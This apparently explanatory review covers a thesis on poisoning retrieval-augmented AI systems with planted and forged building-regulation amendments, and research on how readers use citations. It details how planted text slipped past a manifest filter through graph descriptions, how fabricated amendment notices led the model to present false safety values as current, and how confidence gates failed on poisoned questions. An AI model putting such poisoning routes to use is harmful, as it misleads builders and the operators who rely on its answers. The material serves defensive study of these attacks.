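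He accepts that the experiment does not establish how well such a checker can detect false claims. The 72% refusal rate is specific to this setup, and checking against the exact passages cited would probably lead to far fewer refusals. The thesis recommends building the checker that way and first tuning the refusal rule on clean questions.

A checker with better access to the sources might also have detected disagreements between them, because planted passages usually appeared alongside genuine ones. In the text attack, the answers cited about seven genuine references when five passages were planted, compared with three or four when one was planted. A checker that compared each claim with all of these references could have returned "conflict".

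The value table failed for other reasons. It covered only about half the questions, since a row with one number cannot express a list or an explanation. The graph attack also added false claims about where a provision applies, which did not contradict any number in the table. And the software edited only the graph, so the planted chunks still reached the model. The table changed accuracy on poisoned questions by less than three percentage points in either direction, less than the variation between repeated runs with no defence.

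### How planted text got past the manifest

Five of the attacker's answers survived the manifest filter, and none of them cited a planted chunk. They probably came through LightRAG's graph. During indexing, LightRAG had merged claims from the planted documents into the graph's descriptions, which don't record the documents they came from. The filter removed the planted chunks at query time, but the descriptions went into the prompt unchecked.

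To test this explanation, He captured the complete prompt for two questions, three times each. The false claim appeared in the descriptions all six times and never in the chunks. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens. But the model never produced an attacker's value in 450 replies on the clean collection, so the surviving errors must have come from planted text in some form.

The software therefore has to check documents against the manifest before indexing them. If it rejects an unlisted document then, it never creates any chunks or descriptions of it. A filter applied only at retrieval leaves in place whatever the system has already derived from the document. The same would apply to any system that stores summaries of its sources.

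The adaptive attack revealed no further weakness, but it was a poor test. It relied on rewording the planted chunks, and with all three defences on, the manifest filter kept out every one regardless of wording. One version was meant to revise its text repeatedly against the support checker, but that loop was never connected in the software. Nobody tried an attack written to survive in the graph descriptions, which is the route the results suggest.

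### Official documents that are not on the list yet

A manifest treats a genuine new amendment like a forged one until someone approves it. He measured this drawback using a real 2026 amendment to Approved Document B, which covers fire safety, and 20 questions whose answers depended on the amendment.

| Amendment | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Not in the collection | 3 of 20 |
| In the collection, not on the manifest | 17 of 20 |
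| In the collection and on the manifest | 16 of 20 |

Leaving the amendment off the manifest appeared to do no harm, but only because its text leaked through the graph. The amendment's wording reached the model through the graph's descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where it was distinctive enough to trace, and never through the chunks. If an operator closed the leak by checking documents before indexing, the result for an unapproved amendment should fall to about 3 of 20. Users would then get outdated answers until someone added the amendment to the manifest.

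A database operator can hide new documents until they are approved or show them provisionally. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, compared these policies in a database that continuously receives new documents. When documents stayed hidden until an automatic check had finished, a backlog delayed clean ones by up to 6.3 seconds. When the database showed new documents immediately, they appeared within 3 milliseconds, but searches returned planted documents a median of 34 times before the checks caught up.

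Their compromise makes a new document visible immediately and hides it if no check has approved it by a deadline. This cut the median from 34 to 7. If a document passes later, it becomes visible again, so a clean document can disappear for a while. The deadline limits only how long an unchecked document stays visible. A planted document stays visible if the check wrongly approves it, and users cannot find a clean document that the check wrongly rejects.

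For building rules, it is better to wait for a person to check the source, because the government publishes amendments before they take effect. The larger collections in the thesis contained 2026 amendments at least eighteen days before they came into force. A news search has no such margin, and a human check would take much longer than 6.3 seconds.

Automatic checks on the content of new documents do not fully replace approval by source. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) found that the best such filter caught only 4.2% of coordinated attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. They note that vetting by source identity avoids this limit but needs a system for verifying identities.

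A verified source can still supply false text. Xu and colleagues cite a test of RAGShield, a defence that checks figures in documents such as tax guidance. In that test, an insider with valid signing credentials did as well against provenance checks alone as against no defence. A hash reveals later changes to an approved file, but it does not help here because it matches whatever text the insider signed. Xu and colleagues therefore require a document to pass separate checks on its source and content before the system trusts it.

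### What a confidence gate would have let through

In a later batch, He asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The model rated answers based on the clean collection and answers based on a collection in which the text attack had targeted 75 of the 150 questions, with no defence switched on. The table shows the answers the model rated 5, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

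| Answers rated 5 | Number | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean collection | 405 | 370 | 35 | 91.4% |
| Poisoned collection, all questions | 323 | 199 | 124 | 61.6% |
| Poisoned collection, targeted questions | 134 | 16 | 118 | 11.9% |
| Poisoned collection, other questions | 189 | 183 | 6 | 97% |

On the poisoned collection, a gate that displayed only answers rated 5 would have let through 124 wrong answers out of 323. The threshold could not be raised further because 5 is the top of the scale. Of the 124 errors, 118 were on the targeted questions. An operator who had measured the gate on clean documents would expect about nine in ten displayed answers to be right. That would still hold for the untargeted questions, but only about one in eight displayed answers to the targeted questions was right.

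The rating also stopped separating correct answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.650 on the clean collection to 0.489 on the poisoned one. On the targeted questions alone it was 0.188, so wrong answers usually had higher ratings than correct ones. A model that found the correct value among the planted passages may also have detected the disagreement and lowered its rating. In the graph attack, the share of correct answers that mentioned conflicting sources rose from zero to 9%, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

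The tone of the answers was no better as a warning of errors. The graph attack cut the share of correct answers, excluding refusals, from 90% to 68%, but the share that stated a requirement firmly, with words such as "must" or "shall" and no hedging, fell only from 63% to 59%. The planted passages imitated the official style, and the model probably copied it in its answers.

### Fabricated amendments

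The fabricated-amendment attack changed three values. One false notice raised the required width of certain escape stairs from 800 to 900 mm, and another cut the maximum travel distance in a small block of flats from 4.5 to 3.5 m. The third weakened a safety rule by reducing the required height of barriers at roof edges from 1,100 to 1,000 mm. The model answered a question about each value three times using the main collection and three times using a larger collection of 70 documents that included genuine amendments. All 18 answers cited the relevant false notice and presented its value as the current rule.

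By the strict definition, none of these attacks succeeded. The answers kept the correct value but described it as out of date. A typical answer gave 800 mm as the figure from the 2019 edition and 900 mm as its replacement under the 2026 amendment. Answers were scored only on whether they contained the required values, so 10 of the 18 were marked correct and the other 8 partly correct. A builder who followed any of them would have used the false figure. An attack success rate can therefore be zero even when every attack has worked, and this problem is separate from the effect of refusals.

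He did not test the defences against this attack. A citation gate would probably have passed these answers, as it would other answers based on a planted page. The manifest filter should have kept out the notice's chunks. However, the genuine amendment that was missing from the manifest still reached the model through the graph, and a forged one could do the same. Three cases are also too few to estimate how often such notices work.

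The model confused versions of the rules even without an attacker. On 12 September 2026, He asked about provisions that would take effect at the end of that month. When He asked directly whether a rule was already in force, the system answered correctly on the larger collections. But when the question did not mention this, the system presented a new rule for blocks with a storey at 18 m or higher as current. On the largest collection, with 192 documents, the answer cited the official amendment booklet that contained the rule.

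The answer in that case left out the date on which the rule took effect. Neither a manifest nor an ordinary citation check would have caught the omission, because the source was genuine and contained the rule. To catch such errors, He proposes storing the edition and start date with each known value and requiring every answer to include them. The software could then compare the start date with the date of the question.

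## The Notre Dame trust experiment: what readers do with citations

A builder who opened the amendment booklet cited in that answer could have found the date the rule took effect. Readers have to make this kind of check themselves, so the value of citations depends partly on how many do. In a University of Notre Dame experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how citations affect trust and how often people inspect them.

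On 13 March 2024, each of 303 people recruited online typed ten of their own questions into a website. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the software cut them to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets that revealed a web address when hovered over. Some participants got valid links from a Google search on the answer, while others got random links from the results for earlier participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

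The software added the citations after GPT-4 had answered, so even the valid ones were not faithful. Participants had no way to tell.

### Random links and trust

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

The analysis supports a weaker claim than the abstract's statement that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random." In a regression that controlled for age, education and similar factors, citations added 0.394 points to trust, but random ones reduced that gain by 0.268. Trust was therefore only 0.126 points higher with random citations than with none. Ding and colleagues did not report a test of that difference, and with standard errors of about 0.09 on each estimate, it could easily be due to chance.

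The researchers compared random links directly with no links only for answers where the participant had inspected a random link. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The regression also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten. This makes all the differences less certain than they look, including the lower trust in random links than in valid ones.

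In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Valid reference links and links that were broken or invented raised trust by about the same amount. The random links in the Notre Dame experiment may have been easier to spot, because their addresses often belonged to an unrelated subject.

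### How many readers check

Participants in the Notre Dame experiment inspected a citation on 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. This figure overstates how often they read the source, because hovering over a citation counted as inspecting it but revealed only the address. Of the participants who saw five citations per answer, 58% inspected at least one during the experiment, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of this difference may be accidental, since the mouse is more likely to pass over a citation when there are five.

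People check less when nobody has asked them to rate the answers. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. When a results page included an AI Overview, people clicked one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits. The researchers counted only the first three sources, so the true rate may be slightly higher.

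Readers may not check citations even when they are asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed answers from nine chatbots. They used ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%.

Surveys suggest that people check answers more often than the browsing data indicate. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI chatbots, and about 95% said they verified answers some of the time. Only 14 people said they always did. The survey and the browsing data are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred verifies some of the time. People can also verify an answer without opening its links, and the most common method in the survey was to look for more information online.

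Some readers question the chatbot instead. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in about 98,000 real conversations. In 28.7% of replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. If the chatbot then repeats its claim from the same retrieved pages, the user gains no independent evidence.

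### Why checkers trust less

Participants who inspected citations gave lower trust ratings, but this does not show that checking reduced their trust, because they chose which citations to inspect. Someone who already doubted an answer had more reason to look at its source, and might have given the same low rating without looking. A vague answer could also have caused both the check and the low rating.

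Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that doubt leads to checking. They draw on a theory that treats trust as a willingness to stop monitoring, and their regression uses trust to predict checking. Checking could still lower trust in some cases, such as when the link is irrelevant. To measure that effect, researchers would have to choose at random which answers participants inspect. In this experiment, participants who had inspected a random link did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less.

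### Whether links help readers reject wrong answers

Higher trust does no harm when the answer is right, but Ding and colleagues did not record which answers were right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more answered less accurately themselves when the chatbot was wrong. Other experiments directly measure how often people accept wrong answers.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI system. Half of the system's answers were wrong. Some answers came with three links, some with an explanation, and some with both.

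| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Links led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, while explanations led them to accept more of both. People accepted many wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

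Participants clicked a link in 26% of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the AI system was wrong, those who clicked gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. This comparison has the same problem as the one at Notre Dame, because participants chose when to click.

The links in this experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so a reader could catch an error by noticing that the page contradicted the answer. A good support checker should catch the same errors before the reader sees the answer. A planted page would agree with the false answer, and opening it could make the reader more confident, though none of these experiments tested that.

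### Quoted passages instead of bare links

Quoting the relevant passage saves the reader from searching for it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues at Australia's national science agency asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages selected from it by software, and a third had an AI-written explanation. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported averages for accuracy and acceptance.

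| Help provided | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 91% |
| Quoted passages | 33 | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 98% |

People with quoted passages worked faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they rejected more correct answers. People with the full article were most accurate on answers that combined several facts, perhaps because three passages did not always contain everything needed.

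The AI explanations were the fastest and did the most harm. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, so its explanations often supported wrong answers. The researchers had also told participants that a different AI would check the answer, which falsely reassured them.

The researchers excluded people who rarely opened the material, so these figures describe readers who do check. They counted an answer as wrong only if it disagreed with the article, and quoted passages would not have exposed an error in the article itself.

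Citations to the steps of a data analysis, which opened in a small window beside the chatbot's claim, also helped readers. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with computer code or no explanation. They also tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with the citations than with no explanation. The experiments did not measure whether people acted on the claims.

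### Displayed confidence and hedged wording

A system can show its confidence and let the reader decide, instead of withholding an uncertain answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions, half of which the AI system answered incorrectly. Participants agreed with 52% of the wrong answers when they saw no confidence information, 55% when they saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, 52% when they saw a score for each step of the argument, and 57% when uncertain words were shaded.

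No display improved the accuracy of participants' own answers. One likely reason is that the model was often confident when it was wrong, a fault the researchers left uncorrected because real systems share it. The step-by-step scores also led participants to click links less often, on 32% of answers instead of 56%.

Hedged wording works much better when it appears on the statements that are wrong. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged only the statements they knew were wrong. Readers' acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. When hedges were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of the errors left unhedged went from 56% to 62%.

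That small rise may be due to chance, but readers could reasonably treat a missing hedge as a sign that an answer is safe. Poisoned answers would often lack a hedge, because a model can assign them high confidence, as it did in the building-regulations experiment.

Readers also disagree about what a confidence label means. Of the eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed, one assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and another took 100% to mean that the answer matched its source. In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, the researchers tested several confidence and source labels. Participants rated the accuracy of wrong answers, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, at 3.63 out of 5 on average, barely below the 3.78 for correct ones. Ratings did not differ significantly between labels, or between any label and no label.

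General warnings have had mixed results too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person experiment in which disclaimers and highlighted uncertain words reduced acceptance of wrong advice in some set-ups, but generally did not make people better at following good advice while rejecting bad. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust even when it marked confident passages as well as uncertain ones.

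### How many false answers get through

Suppose 100 readers each receive a false answer with a citation. If 10% check the citation, roughly the rate at Notre Dame, and half of those spot the error, five readers catch it and 95 do not. The general formula is:

uncaught share = 1 − (share who check × share of checkers who catch the error)

The table applies it to other invented cases. The 10% catch rate represents a planted page that states the falsehood clearly.

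| Readers who check | Checkers who catch the error | Uncaught per 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 50% | 99.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 95 |
| 50% | 50% | 75 |
| 50% | 10% | 95 |

Persuading half of all readers to check would help considerably with ordinary citation errors, but with a convincing planted page it would only bring the result back to 95. The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it leaves out readers who reject a false answer without checking.

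### The value of citations that few readers open

A citation can still be useful if only a few people open it. If 100 readers see the same false answer and each independently has a 5% chance of catching the error, the chance that nobody catches it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If one of them reports the error and the company acts on the report, the correction could protect everyone who asks later. Citations work less well against a planted page that misleads nearly everyone who opens it.

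Specialists can check far more citations than ordinary readers do. Ouyang and Narechania's students opened few references, but the researchers examined all 1,517 that the nine chatbots supplied for 30 questions. They visited each address and scored each source on its date, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. The average total ranged from 11.65 out of 20 for Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS to 15.48 for ChatGPT. The audits of AI search tools described earlier also needed links to check.

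Specific citations also let readers prove that a source is false or missing. Biswas and Lin cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting cases that an AI system had invented. Readers can look up a named case but not a vague reference to legal precedent. In the rabies hoax, the link to WKNA49 similarly identified the article behind DuckDuckGo's false answer.

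Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the chatbot replies they analysed referred to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Some of the original links may be missing from the saved conversations, which would also hinder a later audit.

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reviews several large audits, including one of more than 366,000 citations, and warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what the system retrieved. Displayed citations can also send readers to the wrong page, as some did in the CiteShade experiment.

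An operator who wants to trace errors therefore needs to log every passage that reached the model, including those the answer did not cite. The log should contain each passage's text as well as its address, because pages can change, as Germain's hot-dog page did.
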